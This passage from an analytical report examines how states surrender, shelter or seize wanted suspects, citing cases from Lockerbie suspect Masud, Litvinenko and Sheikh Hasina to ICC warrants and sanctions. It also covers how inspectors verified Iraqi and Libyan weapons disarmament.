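The tribunal instead tried the men in their absence from 2014, defended by lawyers who had never spoken to them. One of the five suspects, Mustafa Badreddine, died in Syria in 2016. In 2020 the judges convicted Salim Ayyash and acquitted the other three, but the appeals judges convicted two of those three in 2022. The trial produced a detailed public account of the plot, but none of the convicted men went to prison. The tribunal closed at the end of 2023.

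### Libya's armed groups after 2011

After rebels overthrew Qaddafi in 2011, the new Libyan authorities often had no control over the armed groups holding prisoners in their name. That November, fighters from the town of Zintan captured Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, whom the International Criminal Court wanted for crimes against humanity. Libya asked the court to let it try him at home.

The International Criminal Court can take a case only if the state concerned is unwilling or genuinely unable to prosecute it. In May 2013 its judges found Libya unable, partly because the government could not get Saif al-Islam Gaddafi out of Zintan. For the same reason, the government could not send him to The Hague. The group holding him announced in 2017 that it had released him, and he never stood trial before the court.

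Other Libyan commanders protected their own men. In 2017 the International Criminal Court ordered the arrest of Mahmoud al-Werfalli, an officer in Khalifa Haftar's eastern forces, over a series of killings shown on video. Haftar's command said it was investigating him but later promoted him. The recognised government in Tripoli could not have handed him over, though Haftar almost certainly could have. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in Benghazi in 2021.

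### How Abu Agela Masud reached Washington

Masud, the third Lockerbie suspect, left Libya through the same system of armed groups. He had worked for Libyan intelligence, and Qaddafi's opponents imprisoned him after the revolution. American prosecutors say that in September 2012 he told a Libyan officer questioning him in prison that he had built the bomb and worked with Megrahi and Fhimah. American investigators obtained a record of the interview several years later. The Justice Department charged Masud on 21 December 2020, the 32nd anniversary of the bombing.

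In November 2022 armed men took Masud from his home in Tripoli. The Associated Press later reported, citing Libyan officials, that one militia had passed him to another, from the city of Misrata, which gave him to the Americans. He appeared in a Washington court on 12 December.

Libyans disputed whether this was legal. Libya still had no extradition treaty with the United States, and its law forbids extraditing citizens. Masud's family complained that gunmen had kidnapped him, and the chief prosecutor opened an inquiry. Politicians from the rival eastern administration accused the prime minister in Tripoli, Abdul Hamid Dbeibah, of acting unlawfully, and some feared new claims for compensation.

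Dbeibah admitted within days that his government had taken part. He said the transfer was lawful and that Libya's financial liability for Lockerbie had already been settled. He had a political reason to cooperate. Elections planned for December 2021 had not taken place, his rivals said his mandate had expired, and American goodwill would have helped him stay in office.

So Masud's transfer was partly a surrender and partly a seizure. The United States got a suspect without sanctions and without the neutral venue it had conceded for the first Lockerbie trial. But the way he and the evidence came out of Libya has made the case harder to prove. Masud has pleaded not guilty. He says masked men made him memorise a confession and threatened his family.

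On 19 August 2026, a week before jury selection was due to begin, Combs (2026) reported that the judge, Dabney Friedrich, had warned prosecutors about properly authenticating their evidence (*Judge in Lockerbie trial tells prosecutors 'proceed at your own peril'*). On 24 August she postponed the trial, citing newly discovered evidence, other evidence abroad and the defence's need to decide how to respond (Arab News, *Lockerbie bombing trial postponed by US judge days before start*). Neither side had known about the new evidence until the previous Friday (Arab News, *Lockerbie families face another agonizing wait as final suspect's trial is delayed*, 2026). The judge did not say what it was.

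In September Friedrich said the trial might begin on 11 or 19 January and last about two months, according to The Straits Times' *US trial of alleged Lockerbie bomb-maker may begin in January*. She then set jury selection for 19 January 2027. Masud is in his mid-70s and faces up to life in prison.

### Pakistan's pressure on the Taliban

Pakistan has put far more pressure on Afghanistan than the Security Council put on Lebanon. It wants the Taliban to stop sheltering the TTP, an allied group of Pakistani militants who want to overthrow Pakistan's government.

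On 12 October 2025, after deadly border clashes, Pakistan closed the crossings to trade. Turkey, Qatar and Saudi Arabia helped arrange a ceasefire, but it did not last. NDTV's *Sponsor To Enemy* describes Pakistani air strikes in February 2026, first on insurgents and then on major Afghan cities and Taliban military posts. Pakistan's defence minister spoke of "open war". In March the Taliban said that a strike on a drug rehabilitation hospital in Kabul had killed at least 400 people. Pakistan denied this and said it had hit military targets.

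Pakistan struck ten places in Afghanistan on 24 September, after three fairly quiet months (Shahzad, 2026, *Explainer-What has turned the Afghan Taliban and Pakistan from partners to foes?*). Pakistan said it was retaliating for drones, which the Taliban denied sending. It struck again about a week later. The Taliban said nine women and children had died, while Pakistan said it had killed 22 militants (Press TV, 2026, *Taliban say Pakistani airstrikes in Afghanistan kill 9 civilians*).

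By early December the air strikes had apparently stopped, but the trade ban had not:

- Pakistan had carried out no air strikes since the Russian interior minister visited on 12 October and reportedly proposed a halt. This comes from a Radio Free Europe report relayed by Korybko, in *What Could A Russian-Mediated Afghan-Pakistani De-Escalation Deal Look Like?*
- Pakistan's foreign ministry said on 20 November that the borders remained closed and no trade was taking place, according to Khaama Press' *Torkham Customs Agents Urge Pakistan to Reopen Afghanistan* (2026).
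- The Taliban's foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, said in late November that no talks were under way and that Afghans did not yield to pressure, according to Al-Manar, a television channel run by Hezbollah.
- Fighting went on inside Pakistan. In mid-November its army claimed to have killed 98 militants in operations announced over two days, as Khaama Press' *Pakistan Kills 24 Militants, Including Two Afghans, in Operations* reported.

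The closure has hurt both countries. Before it, 43.7 percent of Afghanistan's exports went to or through Pakistan. The World Bank estimated in November that other routes had replaced about two-thirds of the lost market, which leaves a loss of roughly 15 percent of Afghan exports. Afghan imports now come almost entirely through Iran and Central Asia.

Mahsud's *Has Pakistan closed its own leverage?* reports that Pakistan's exports to Afghanistan fell from $1.39 billion to $358 million in a year, and argues that the border closure has changed trade routes without reducing terrorism. Khaama Press' *Pakistan-Afghanistan Trade Falls 74% to $358 Million* gives nearly the same figures for trade in both directions, so it is unclear exactly what the figures measure. Either way, S in the decision rule gets smaller as Afghan traders settle into new routes, and Pakistan may find it hard to win them back.

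It is hard to tell how much of this is due to inability. The Taliban deny that anyone attacks Pakistan from Afghan soil and call the TTP an internal Pakistani problem, but they do not claim to be too weak to stop it. According to Outlook India's *TTP, Border Tensions, Strikes*, the UN Monitoring Team found in 2026 that the Taliban had given the group more freedom and support. This suggests that they are unwilling to stop it.

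But disarming the TTP would also be dangerous. It has thousands of fighters, many of whom fought alongside the Taliban against the Americans, and some might join Islamic State's Afghan branch if the Taliban turned on them. *Pakistan Welcomes China's Mediation but Says More Action Needed* (Rahmati 2026) reports that Pakistan itself acknowledged in September that the Taliban had taken some measures, though with limited effect. The Taliban could probably do much more, but perhaps not everything Pakistan demands.

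### When a host is "unwilling or unable"

A state may use force on a host's territory only with the host's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence. Some governments claim that self-defence allows them to attack an armed group abroad if the group has attacked them and the host is unwilling or unable to stop it.

Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* finds that South Africa used a version of this argument to justify attacking guerrillas in Zambia in 1980, as did Israel for its attacks in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey for its attacks in northern Iraq in 1996. The United States relied on it to justify the bin Laden raid and, in 2014, the bombing of Islamic State in Syria.

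In 2016 the legal scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks counted ten states that had explicitly endorsed the test, including the United States, Britain, Israel, Turkey, Russia and Australia. Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and Ecuador had objected. Mexico and Brazil have also criticised it, and China has said that force on another state's territory needs that state's consent. Germany argued more narrowly that the Syrian government had lost effective control of the area from which Islamic State was attacking.

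Ten states are a small share of the UN's 193 members. Supporters can point out that few governments protested when the United States bombed Islamic State, but governments may have stayed silent only because none wanted to defend that group. In 2005 the International Court of Justice left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces when the host state is not responsible for them.

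The test also needs a way to measure ability. Terranova quotes a list by the lawyer Irène Couzigou, who would ask whether:

- the attacks form a continuing pattern;
- the host makes such attacks a crime;
- it investigates them in detail;
- it arrests, prosecutes or extradites the attackers;
- it complies with any Security Council sanctions on them.

Most of these questions are about effort. A poor country might do everything on the list except catch the attackers and still lose its protection from foreign force because it was poor. For this reason Terranova, whose main concern is armed groups that use AI, would drop "unable" from the test. But her proposal would leave a victim state with no lawful way to respond to attacks from territory that nobody governs, unless the host consented or the Security Council acted.

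The test also discourages honesty. A host that admits it cannot control a group gives other states half the justification for bombing its territory, so it may prefer to deny that the group is there. The test permits force only to stop attacks, so it would not have entitled anyone to send troops into Beirut to arrest the Hariri suspects for a bombing six years earlier.

### Helping, paying or going in

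If a host really is unable to act, outsiders have several alternatives to punishing it.

| Method | When it might work | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building capacity | The host wants the suspect caught and can wait | Takes years, and the suspect's protectors may get the weapons | American aid to Lebanon's army, which did not arrest the Hariri suspects |
| Paying the holder | Whoever has the suspect does not value him much | Encourages others to seize people for money | Libya reportedly paid Mauritania about $200 million in 2012 around the time it returned Abdullah Senoussi |
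| Joint operation | At least one local unit is reliable | Someone may warn the suspect | Pakistani and American agents caught Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the 11 September attacks, in 2003 |
| Seizure | The host has no control or would leak the plan | Violates the host's sovereignty if it has not agreed, and may bring retaliation against its leaders | American commandos captured Abu Anas al-Libi in Tripoli in 2013 |

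A joint operation has the clearest advantages when the host is willing. The outsiders supply intelligence, the host supplies legal authority and local knowledge, and A falls because the raid is more likely to be short. Payment is cheaper than war or a long embargo, but in a country like Libya the money goes to armed groups that already weaken the state.

Seizing a suspect is the quickest method, but it may put the host's leaders in danger. The United States wanted al-Libi over the 1998 embassy bombings. Five days after the Americans captured him, gunmen abducted the Libyan prime minister, Ali Zeidan, from his hotel and held him for several hours. Some of them said they were punishing his government for allowing the capture, although it had publicly demanded an explanation from Washington. Al-Libi died of liver disease in 2015, days before his trial was due to start.

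## Powerful states that refuse, 2007–2026

Pressure on Libya and Serbia worked partly because other governments could punish or reward them without much harm to themselves. This is much harder when a great power backs the suspects. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over territory held by Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, more than the Lockerbie bombing did. A year later eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to set up an international tribunal for the case, but Russia vetoed it. In 2022 a Dutch court tried two Russians and a Ukrainian in absentia and convicted them of murder, but none has gone to prison for the killings.

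### What power changes

The most obvious protection is the veto. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each block any Security Council decision on sanctions, including sanctions on themselves or on friendly states.

Trade also protects powerful states. Italy and Germany would not give up Libyan oil in 1993, even though Libya was a small country with few allies. Before 2022 Russia supplied about 40 percent of the European Union's imported gas, so any government that wanted to isolate Russia over one murder would have had trouble finding partners. Powerful states can also retaliate by expelling diplomats, closing markets or arresting foreigners.

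The earlier decision rule describes the host's choice. The government that wants the suspect has a choice too, and an equally rough rule for it is that it presses hard only if

pG > K + T

where:

- G is what getting the suspect is worth to it;
- p is the chance that pressure will deliver him;
- K is what its own sanctions cost it;
- T is the expected cost of retaliation.

As an invented example, suppose G = 10. Against a weak host, p might be 0.4, K = 1 and T = 0, so pG is 4 and K + T is 1. Against a powerful host, p might be 0.1, K = 3 and T = 3, so pG is 1 and K + T is 6, and the government does little more than complain. This difference may help explain why powerful states seldom appear in studies of failed sanctions. Governments usually don't impose serious sanctions on them over a suspect.

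### Russia and the Litvinenko suspects

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer who had become a British citizen, died of radioactive polonium poisoning in London in November 2006. In May 2007 British prosecutors decided to charge Andrei Lugovoi, a former KGB bodyguard, and Britain asked Russia to extradite him. Russia refused because its constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

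Russia had a respectable legal argument. Both countries belonged to the European Convention on Extradition, which lets a state refuse to extradite its nationals if it is willing to submit the case to its own prosecutors. Russia offered to do so if Britain sent the evidence. Britain did not trust the courts of a state that was itself a suspect, just as it had not trusted Libya's over Lockerbie. But this time Britain could not ask the Security Council to override the treaty.

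In July 2007 Britain expelled four Russian diplomats, restricted visas for Russian officials and stopped cooperating with the FSB, Russia's security service. Russia expelled four British diplomats and ended cooperation against terrorism. That December Lugovoi won a seat in the Duma, which gave him immunity from prosecution in Russia.

Britain then did very little for several years. In 2013 the home secretary, Theresa May, acknowledged that international relations had been one factor in her refusal to hold a public inquiry. The government agreed to an inquiry in July 2014, days after flight 17 was destroyed. Its chairman, Sir Robert Owen, concluded in 2016 that Lugovoi and Dmitry Kovtun had poisoned Litvinenko, probably on the FSB's orders and with President Putin's approval. Britain froze the two men's assets, which probably had little effect on them in Moscow. Kovtun died in 2022.

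Britain's response had been mild, but a stronger one also failed after Sergei Skripal, another former Russian officer, was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018. More than twenty countries joined Britain in expelling over a hundred Russian officials. Russia expelled a similar number and handed nobody over.

### American agents convicted in Italy

In February 2003 CIA officers seized Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr, an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar, on a street in Milan. They flew him to Egypt, where, he said, his interrogators tortured him. Italian prosecutors traced the team largely through its mobile phones. In November 2009 a Milan court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, nearly all of them CIA officers, and an appeals court later convicted three more.

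In 2007 the State Department's legal adviser, John Bellinger, said that the United States would not hand over American officials if Italy asked for them. The extradition treaty between the two countries rules out nationality as a ground for refusal, but Washington did not need a legal excuse, because successive Italian justice ministers declined to forward the prosecutors' extradition requests.

Italy's courts wanted the agents, but its governments applied no pressure. Italy was a NATO ally that hosted American bases, and its own military intelligence service had been involved in the abduction. In 2013 the Italian president pardoned the one American air force officer among those convicted, and later presidents and courts reduced or cancelled other penalties.

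The convictions did restrict travel. Panama detained Robert Lady, the CIA's former chief in Milan, in July 2013, but let him fly to the United States the next day. Portugal arrested another former officer, Sabrina de Sousa, in 2015 and was about to send her to Italy in 2017 when the Italian president shortened her sentence so she did not have to go to prison. None of the 26 served a prison sentence in Italy.

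### India and Sheikh Hasina

India has spent two years considering Bangladesh's request to surrender Sheikh Hasina, the former Bangladeshi prime minister, and has not refused it. Hasina fled to India in August 2024, after a student-led uprising in which the UN estimates that up to 1,400 people died. In November 2025 a Bangladeshi tribunal sentenced her to death in her absence. Dawn's *Dhaka again asks India for Hasina’s extradition* (2025) reports that Bangladesh then asked again, for the third time by a local newspaper's count, and that India had only "noted" the verdict.

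India and Bangladesh have had an extradition treaty since 2013. It excludes political offences, but lists twelve crimes, including murder, that do not count as political, according to Ajker Patrika's *Indian Courts, Not Government, Will Decide Sheikh Hasina Extradition, Say Senior Officials*. The officials in that article said the extradition decision would be neither political nor diplomatic.

Under India's Extradition Act, the government decides whether to put a request before a magistrate, and it can refuse surrender even if the magistrate finds a case. The courts can stop an extradition but cannot make the government carry one out. IBC World News' *B’desh seeks Sheikh Hasina's extradition from India* (2026) reported that India's high commissioner in Dhaka said nobody could give a timeframe.

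Bangladesh has few ways to press India for a quick decision. India surrounds it on three sides and exports several times as much to Bangladesh as it imports. In the spring of 2025, during a trade quarrel, India stopped Bangladeshi exporters from sending goods through its airports and closed its land crossings to their clothing. India did not link these steps to Hasina, but they showed how a serious dispute might hurt Bangladesh. Bangladesh has kept requesting her extradition while repairing relations. Laskar notes in *Dhaka's request for Sheikh Hasina's extradition is being examined, says India* that ties improved somewhat after Tarique Rahman's government took office in 2026, and that his foreign minister visited New Delhi in April. India therefore loses little by waiting, and handing over an old ally to be hanged would worry its other friends in the region.

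Hasina announced that she would go home on 16 December 2026, the anniversary of Bangladesh's victory in its war of independence. India's foreign ministry said that a citizen's voluntary return was separate from the extradition request, according to bdnews24.com's *India says Hasina's plan to return to Bangladesh is ‘separate from extradition request’* (2026). Her return would rid India of the problem without India having to hand her over. Serbia's "voluntary" surrenders in 2005 had a similar appeal.

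But Bangladesh does not want her back on those terms. It revoked her diplomatic passport and has now refused her a new one, as Darshan writes in *Death Penalty or Victory Day?* Ministers insist that India must extradite her, although they also say they would arrest her on arrival. They probably want to control the timing, and an extradition would imply that India accepted the verdict.

The government also had reason to fear disorder. About 17 people died in political violence after her announcement, according to ABC News' *Hasina says her return could be delayed as Bangladesh's government insists* (2026). Police arrested 11,772 members of her party in November alone, Rai reports in *Sheikh Hasina postpones Bangladesh return, vows to return by year-end*. In early December Hasina said she would still return by the end of the year but would not announce the date.

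### Visitors wanted by the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court has no police, so it relies on its about 120 member states to arrest suspects who enter their territory. In March 2023 its judges ordered the arrest of President Putin over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. When he visited Mongolia, a member state, in September 2024, the government received him with an honour guard and did not arrest him.

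Mongolia is not powerful, but it lies between Russia and China. A government spokesman pointed out that the country imported about 95 percent of its petroleum products from its neighbours. In the host's decision rule, V, the value of the guest, was the value of good relations with Russia, which was very large. The only penalty came that October, when the judges found that Mongolia had broken its obligations. They referred the matter to the assembly of member states, which can criticise a member but has no real means of punishing it.

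Hungary had more choice than Mongolia when, in April 2025, it received the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom the court wanted for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, had invited him the day after the court issued the warrant. As the visit began, Orbán's government announced that Hungary would leave the court. Withdrawal takes a year to take effect, so Hungary was still obliged to arrest Netanyahu. In July the judges found against Hungary, with no more practical effect than their finding against Mongolia.

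The warrants still restrict their targets' travel. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in August 2023 because the South African government might have had to arrest him. Suspects face a greater risk of arrest if they lose power. In March 2025 the Philippine government arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte, who had fallen out with his successor, and sent him to The Hague.

### Sanctions on the court

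The United States, which has never joined the court, has used sanctions to protect suspects. In 2020 it sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation that covered American conduct in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021. In February 2025 President Trump authorised new ones, mainly because of the warrant for Netanyahu, and by the end of the year his administration had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors.

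One of them was Kimberly Prost, formerly the UN's Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda list. The United States listed her for a 2020 ruling that allowed the Afghanistan investigation. She has said she lost her credit cards, because banks outside the United States also avoid people on American lists. American sanctions have no equivalent ombudsperson to review her case.

The sanctions had not forced the judges to withdraw the warrant for Netanyahu by the end of 2025. But they make the court's work slower and more expensive, and a judge deciding on the next case against a protected suspect now has to consider how sanctions could affect her own bank account. Several European governments condemned the sanctions but did not use the blocking law that the EU had adopted in 1996 in response to measures such as the US Iran and Libya Sanctions Act.

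### What replaces surrender

If the host state will not hand over a suspect, the simplest alternative is to wait for the suspect to travel. This works best on people who take holidays abroad and do not know they have been charged. In 2014 American agents arrested Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole credit-card numbers, at an airport in the Maldives. His father was a member of the Duma, and Russia called the arrest a kidnapping. In 2017 an American court sentenced Seleznev to 27 years in prison.

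Seleznev served about ten years, counting from his arrest. On 1 August 2024, at Ankara airport, Russia and its ally Belarus released 16 prisoners, and the United States, Germany, Poland, Norway and Slovenia released eight Russians, including him. Putin most wanted Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for murdering a Chechen exile in a Berlin park. The next day the Kremlin admitted that Krasikov worked for the FSB.

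Those freed by Russia included the American journalist Evan Gershkovich, whom a Russian court had convicted of spying two weeks earlier after a closed trial. It is hard to blame Germany for releasing Krasikov when innocent people were in Russian prisons. But if a state can arrest foreigners at will and use them as leverage to get its agents back, even a conviction abroad becomes less of a deterrent.

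Trials in absentia, like those over the UTA bombing and Hariri's murder, avoid this problem because there is no prisoner to exchange. But many countries will not extradite someone convicted in such a trial unless he can get a retrial.

Finally, a strong state can seize a suspect by force. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The raid killed dozens of people. Many governments called it illegal, but the American veto ruled out any action by the Security Council. No state could do the same in Moscow or Washington without risking a nuclear war.

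### The weakening of UN enforcement

Powerful states can also protect others from sanctions the UN Security Council has already adopted. The OAU's defiance of the sanctions on Libya was serious, but none of its members had a veto.

From 2009 a panel of experts investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members of the Security Council voted to renew the panel's mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. Russia said the sanctions were outdated and needed an expiry date. It was also receiving North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of resolutions it had voted for, and the panel had begun to report on this. The panel closed at the end of April.

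The sanctions themselves stayed in force, because they had no expiry date and any Western permanent member could veto lifting them. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, formed their own monitoring team. It can gather much of the same evidence, but because it does not represent the UN, a government that dislikes its findings can more easily call them partisan.

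The dispute over Iran went further, because it concerned whether the sanctions existed. When the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement in resolution 2231, it ended its earlier sanctions on Iran but included a procedure, usually called snapback, that a veto could not stop:

1. A party to the agreement notifies the Council that Iran is seriously failing to comply.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
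3. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in September, as did a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision. The sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China said that the three European governments had broken the agreement themselves and so could not use the procedure, and that the restored sanctions were void.

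The European position seems stronger on the text of the resolution, though the Russian argument had a loose precedent. In 2020 the United States claimed to have triggered snapback two years after leaving the agreement, and almost every other member of the Council, including Britain and France, ignored the claim. But in 2025 two permanent members rejected sanctions that most of the Council considered binding. A host that could count on Russia or China might now expect UN sanctions to have much less effect, which would lower q.

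UN sanctions can still work when no permanent member of the Security Council opposes them, as in the case of Libya in 1992. The Council renewed the Taliban sanctions unanimously in February 2026.

### The American order on states that tolerate cybercrime

With the Council divided, the United States has relied more on its own penalties. On 6 March 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, which told federal agencies to produce a plan against foreign cybercrime groups by 4 July (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, *White House Announces Cybercrime Executive Order*, 2026). The order covers ransomware, fraud and sexual extortion (full text in White House, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*).

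Section 4 of the order requires the Secretary of State to demand that host states act against criminal organisations on their territory and cooperate more with American police. States that "tolerate" the crimes are to face consequences such as less aid, targeted sanctions, visa restrictions, trade penalties and the expulsion of complicit officials and diplomats. The order does not define toleration or explain what a government has to do to escape the penalties. Sudan faced similar uncertainty in 1996. The order does not require states to hand over the criminals, so a host could presumably comply by prosecuting them itself.

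The administration has so far concentrated on scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar, where many of the workers are themselves victims of trafficking. American officials estimate that such centres in Southeast Asia took at least $18.2 billion from Americans in 2025. The main measures that officials or lawyers have linked to the order are:

- In April the Treasury froze the American assets of Kok An, a Cambodian senator, and 28 people and companies in his network (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans*).
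- In June it listed 35 more targets connected with the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*). The company rejects the allegations, as Young, Davies and Yan (2026) report in *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia’s Prince Group*.
- It later listed Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace that had handled more than $24 billion since about 2022 (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026)).
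- On 23 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on cybercriminals and, in some cases, their families. The policy named no country or person, according to Mint's *US unveils global visa policy targeting cybercriminals and online scammers*.
- On 19 November the Treasury listed a Cambodian businessman, two of his companies and two commanders of an armed group in Myanmar (Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026)).

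In September the State Department also moved to restrict visas for 32 people, most of them linked to the Prince Group. Its statement, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *September 21, 2026* (2026), does not mention the order.

All these measures apply to people and companies, and none cuts a government's aid, raises tariffs on its goods or expels its diplomats. The listing of a sitting senator comes closest to pressure on a state. *State Department imposes visa restrictions on foreign cyber scammers* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Rubio also discussed scam centres with Cambodia's foreign minister on the day he announced the visa policy. IANS's *US sanctions Cambodia, Myanmar scam enablers* reports that after the November round the State Department only urged governments in the region to close the centres and prosecute those responsible.

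It is also unclear how much the order has added. The Treasury made its listings under older orders and had already sanctioned the Prince Group and 146 associated targets in October 2025, five months before Trump signed this one. CyberScoop's *Rubio restricts visas for sextortionists, cyber scammers* (2026) reports that some experts doubt visa bans matter much to criminals who live abroad, though others think they may deter people who want to travel freely.

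Cambodia made its most important concession before the order, in January 2026, when it arrested the Prince Group's chairman, Chen Zhi, and sent him to China, where he was born. American prosecutors had charged him in October 2025. Sanctions may have helped persuade Cambodia that he was no longer worth protecting, but it gave him to its most important ally rather than to the United States, which had imposed them.

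## Checking a surrender when the thing can be hidden or copied, 1991–2025

When Cambodia sent Chen Zhi to China in January 2026, nobody needed inspectors to confirm the surrender. The Chinese police could identify him, and having him in custody proved that Cambodia no longer held him. The arrival of the Lockerbie suspects in the Netherlands was just as easy to confirm.

A state sheltering a suspect can lie about where he is, but once it hands him over, it no longer has him. A surrender of weapons is harder to check because the state can hand over some and hide the rest, and a surrender of information is harder still because the state can keep copies of everything it hands over.

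### Iraq and the missing records

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had to declare what it had, and UN inspectors would check the declarations and supervise the destruction. Sanctions would continue in the meantime.

Duelfer (2010), who later became the inspectors' deputy head, recalls that Iraq at first turned over only its most obvious Scud missiles and chemical weapons. Within weeks it was keeping inspectors out of places they knew contained weapons material. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, keeping few records. It probably did this to get rid of the evidence that it had lied.

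The inspectors then had to work by subtraction. Suppose that Iraq had made 10,000 chemical shells, fired 6,000 in its war with Iran and destroyed 3,000 under supervision. That leaves 1,000. If Iraq blew them up in the desert without keeping a list, 1,000 shells are missing from the accounts, and if it buried them for later use, the same 1,000 are missing. A 10 percent error in the number fired would itself account for 600 of them. (These figures are invented, but the real accounts had gaps of this kind.)

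Missing records do not always mean that someone is hiding something. But Saddam Hussein's government made a habit of not writing things down and was practised at evading inspectors, according to PBS's (2004) summary of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report. Duelfer led the group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the American invasion.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes and fled to Jordan in August 1995. He was the best source of information about the weapons, but the effect of his defection was misleading. He told inspectors that he had ordered all the weapons destroyed, which was essentially right. After he fled, however, Iraq led the inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm and admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. The documents showed that Iraq had been lying for four years, and this made a much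 deeper impression than Kamel's statement.

### Why Baghdad kept others guessing

Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved him in the war with Iran, and that the threat of using them had helped stop American troops short of Baghdad in 1991, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*. Proving to the UN that he had none left would also have proved it to Iran. The Survey Group concluded that he was deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL reports that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons, so even honest answers from them could not have settled the question for inspectors.

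He also wanted the sanctions lifted. According to the Survey Group's summary, quoted in Reason's *The WMD Side of the Sanctions Debate*, he tried to cooperate enough to end them while keeping his scientists' knowledge and limiting foreign intrusion and loss of face. Even full cooperation might not have ended the sanctions. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that they should end once Iraq had complied on weapons.

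In late 2002, under threat of invasion, Saddam let inspectors back in and declared that Iraq had no banned weapons. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* argues that Iraq had by then deceived the UN for so long that its cooperation no longer persuaded anyone. The American and British governments dismissed the declaration. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) calls it the most accurate account of Iraq's weapons programmes yet assembled. That may be too generous, since the declaration left many old gaps unexplained, but it was right that Iraq had no banned weapons.

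The Survey Group found that Iraq's capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991" (quoted in emptywheel, *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein*, 2009). It found no evidence that Iraq had moved weapons abroad. It thought Saddam had intended to rebuild the programmes after sanctions ended, but had no written plan as evidence. The Taipei Times article calls the evidence for this intention hearsay and conjecture.

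The group had an occupying army behind it and could question Saddam and his officials in prison. It still left open a small possibility that weapons remained, as Britain's Iraq Inquiry notes. Between 2004 and 2011, American troops came across about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, all made before 1991. These were leftovers rather than the arsenal Washington had described, but nobody had accounted for them.

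### Libya lets the inspectors in

Libya gave up its weapons programmes voluntarily in December 2003, for reasons that historians still dispute. It invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, to check that its remaining nuclear work was peaceful. American and British teams shipped the most sensitive equipment and documents to the United States within months. The table shows what happened to each part of the programmes and what became known later.

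| What Libya had | What it did with it | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges and thousands of parts | Let the Americans and British remove them | Libya had first met the supplier, A. Q. Khan, in 1984, although its declaration began the centrifuge story in 1995 |
| About two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | Declared it to the inspectors | The IAEA traced the transport route but could not establish where the gas came from |
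| Chemical weapons | Declared about 23 tonnes of mustard agent and destroyed some 3,500 empty bombs | In 2011 the government that replaced Qaddafi's declared more mustard agent and artillery shells |
| A nuclear warhead design | Handed over the documents, which the IAEA sealed | Members of Khan's network had similar and newer documents |
| Plans for nuclear plants, on microfiche | Left them out of its 2003 declaration and showed them to inspectors in 2006 | Numbering on the two boxes suggested that others were missing |

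The seizure of the ship *BBC China* in October 2003 helped with the checking as well as the bargaining. The centrifuge parts on board came from a factory in Malaysia, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*. Investigators could trace the manufacturers and compare what they had made with what Libya declared. But the search of the ship was incomplete. One container of parts reportedly stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004, and Libya told the Americans about it.

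The IAEA's final assessment, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), called Libya's statements "consistent" with the findings if the available evidence supported them, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little evidence to confirm them but nothing credible against them. The IAEA applied the first phrase to what Libya said about the later centrifuge purchases, for which it had equipment, samples, payment records and shipping papers. It applied the second to Libya's statement that it had never worked on the warhead design.

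The microfiches are an example of how the inspectors dealt with missing records. Former employees of a company that had supplied Libya told the IAEA about the plans, one of which was for a plant that could recover about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. Inspectors used the drawings to identify some of the engineering firms and interviewed several of the engineers. The engineers had worked on the designs in 1986. They knew that the project was secret and meant for a hot, dry climate, but they did not know who the client was. The most sensitive sections of the plans were missing, and Libya said it had never had them. The IAEA found no sign of the plants themselves.

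Libya had gaps in its records too, which it blamed on repeated reorganisations. The IAEA could tolerate them because Libya gave inspectors more access than any treaty required and answered questions about its omissions, and because people outside Libya could confirm much of its account. Iraq had cooperated much less until the last few months before the war. However, the shells Libya declared in 2011 show that even a cooperative government can hold something back or lose track of it.

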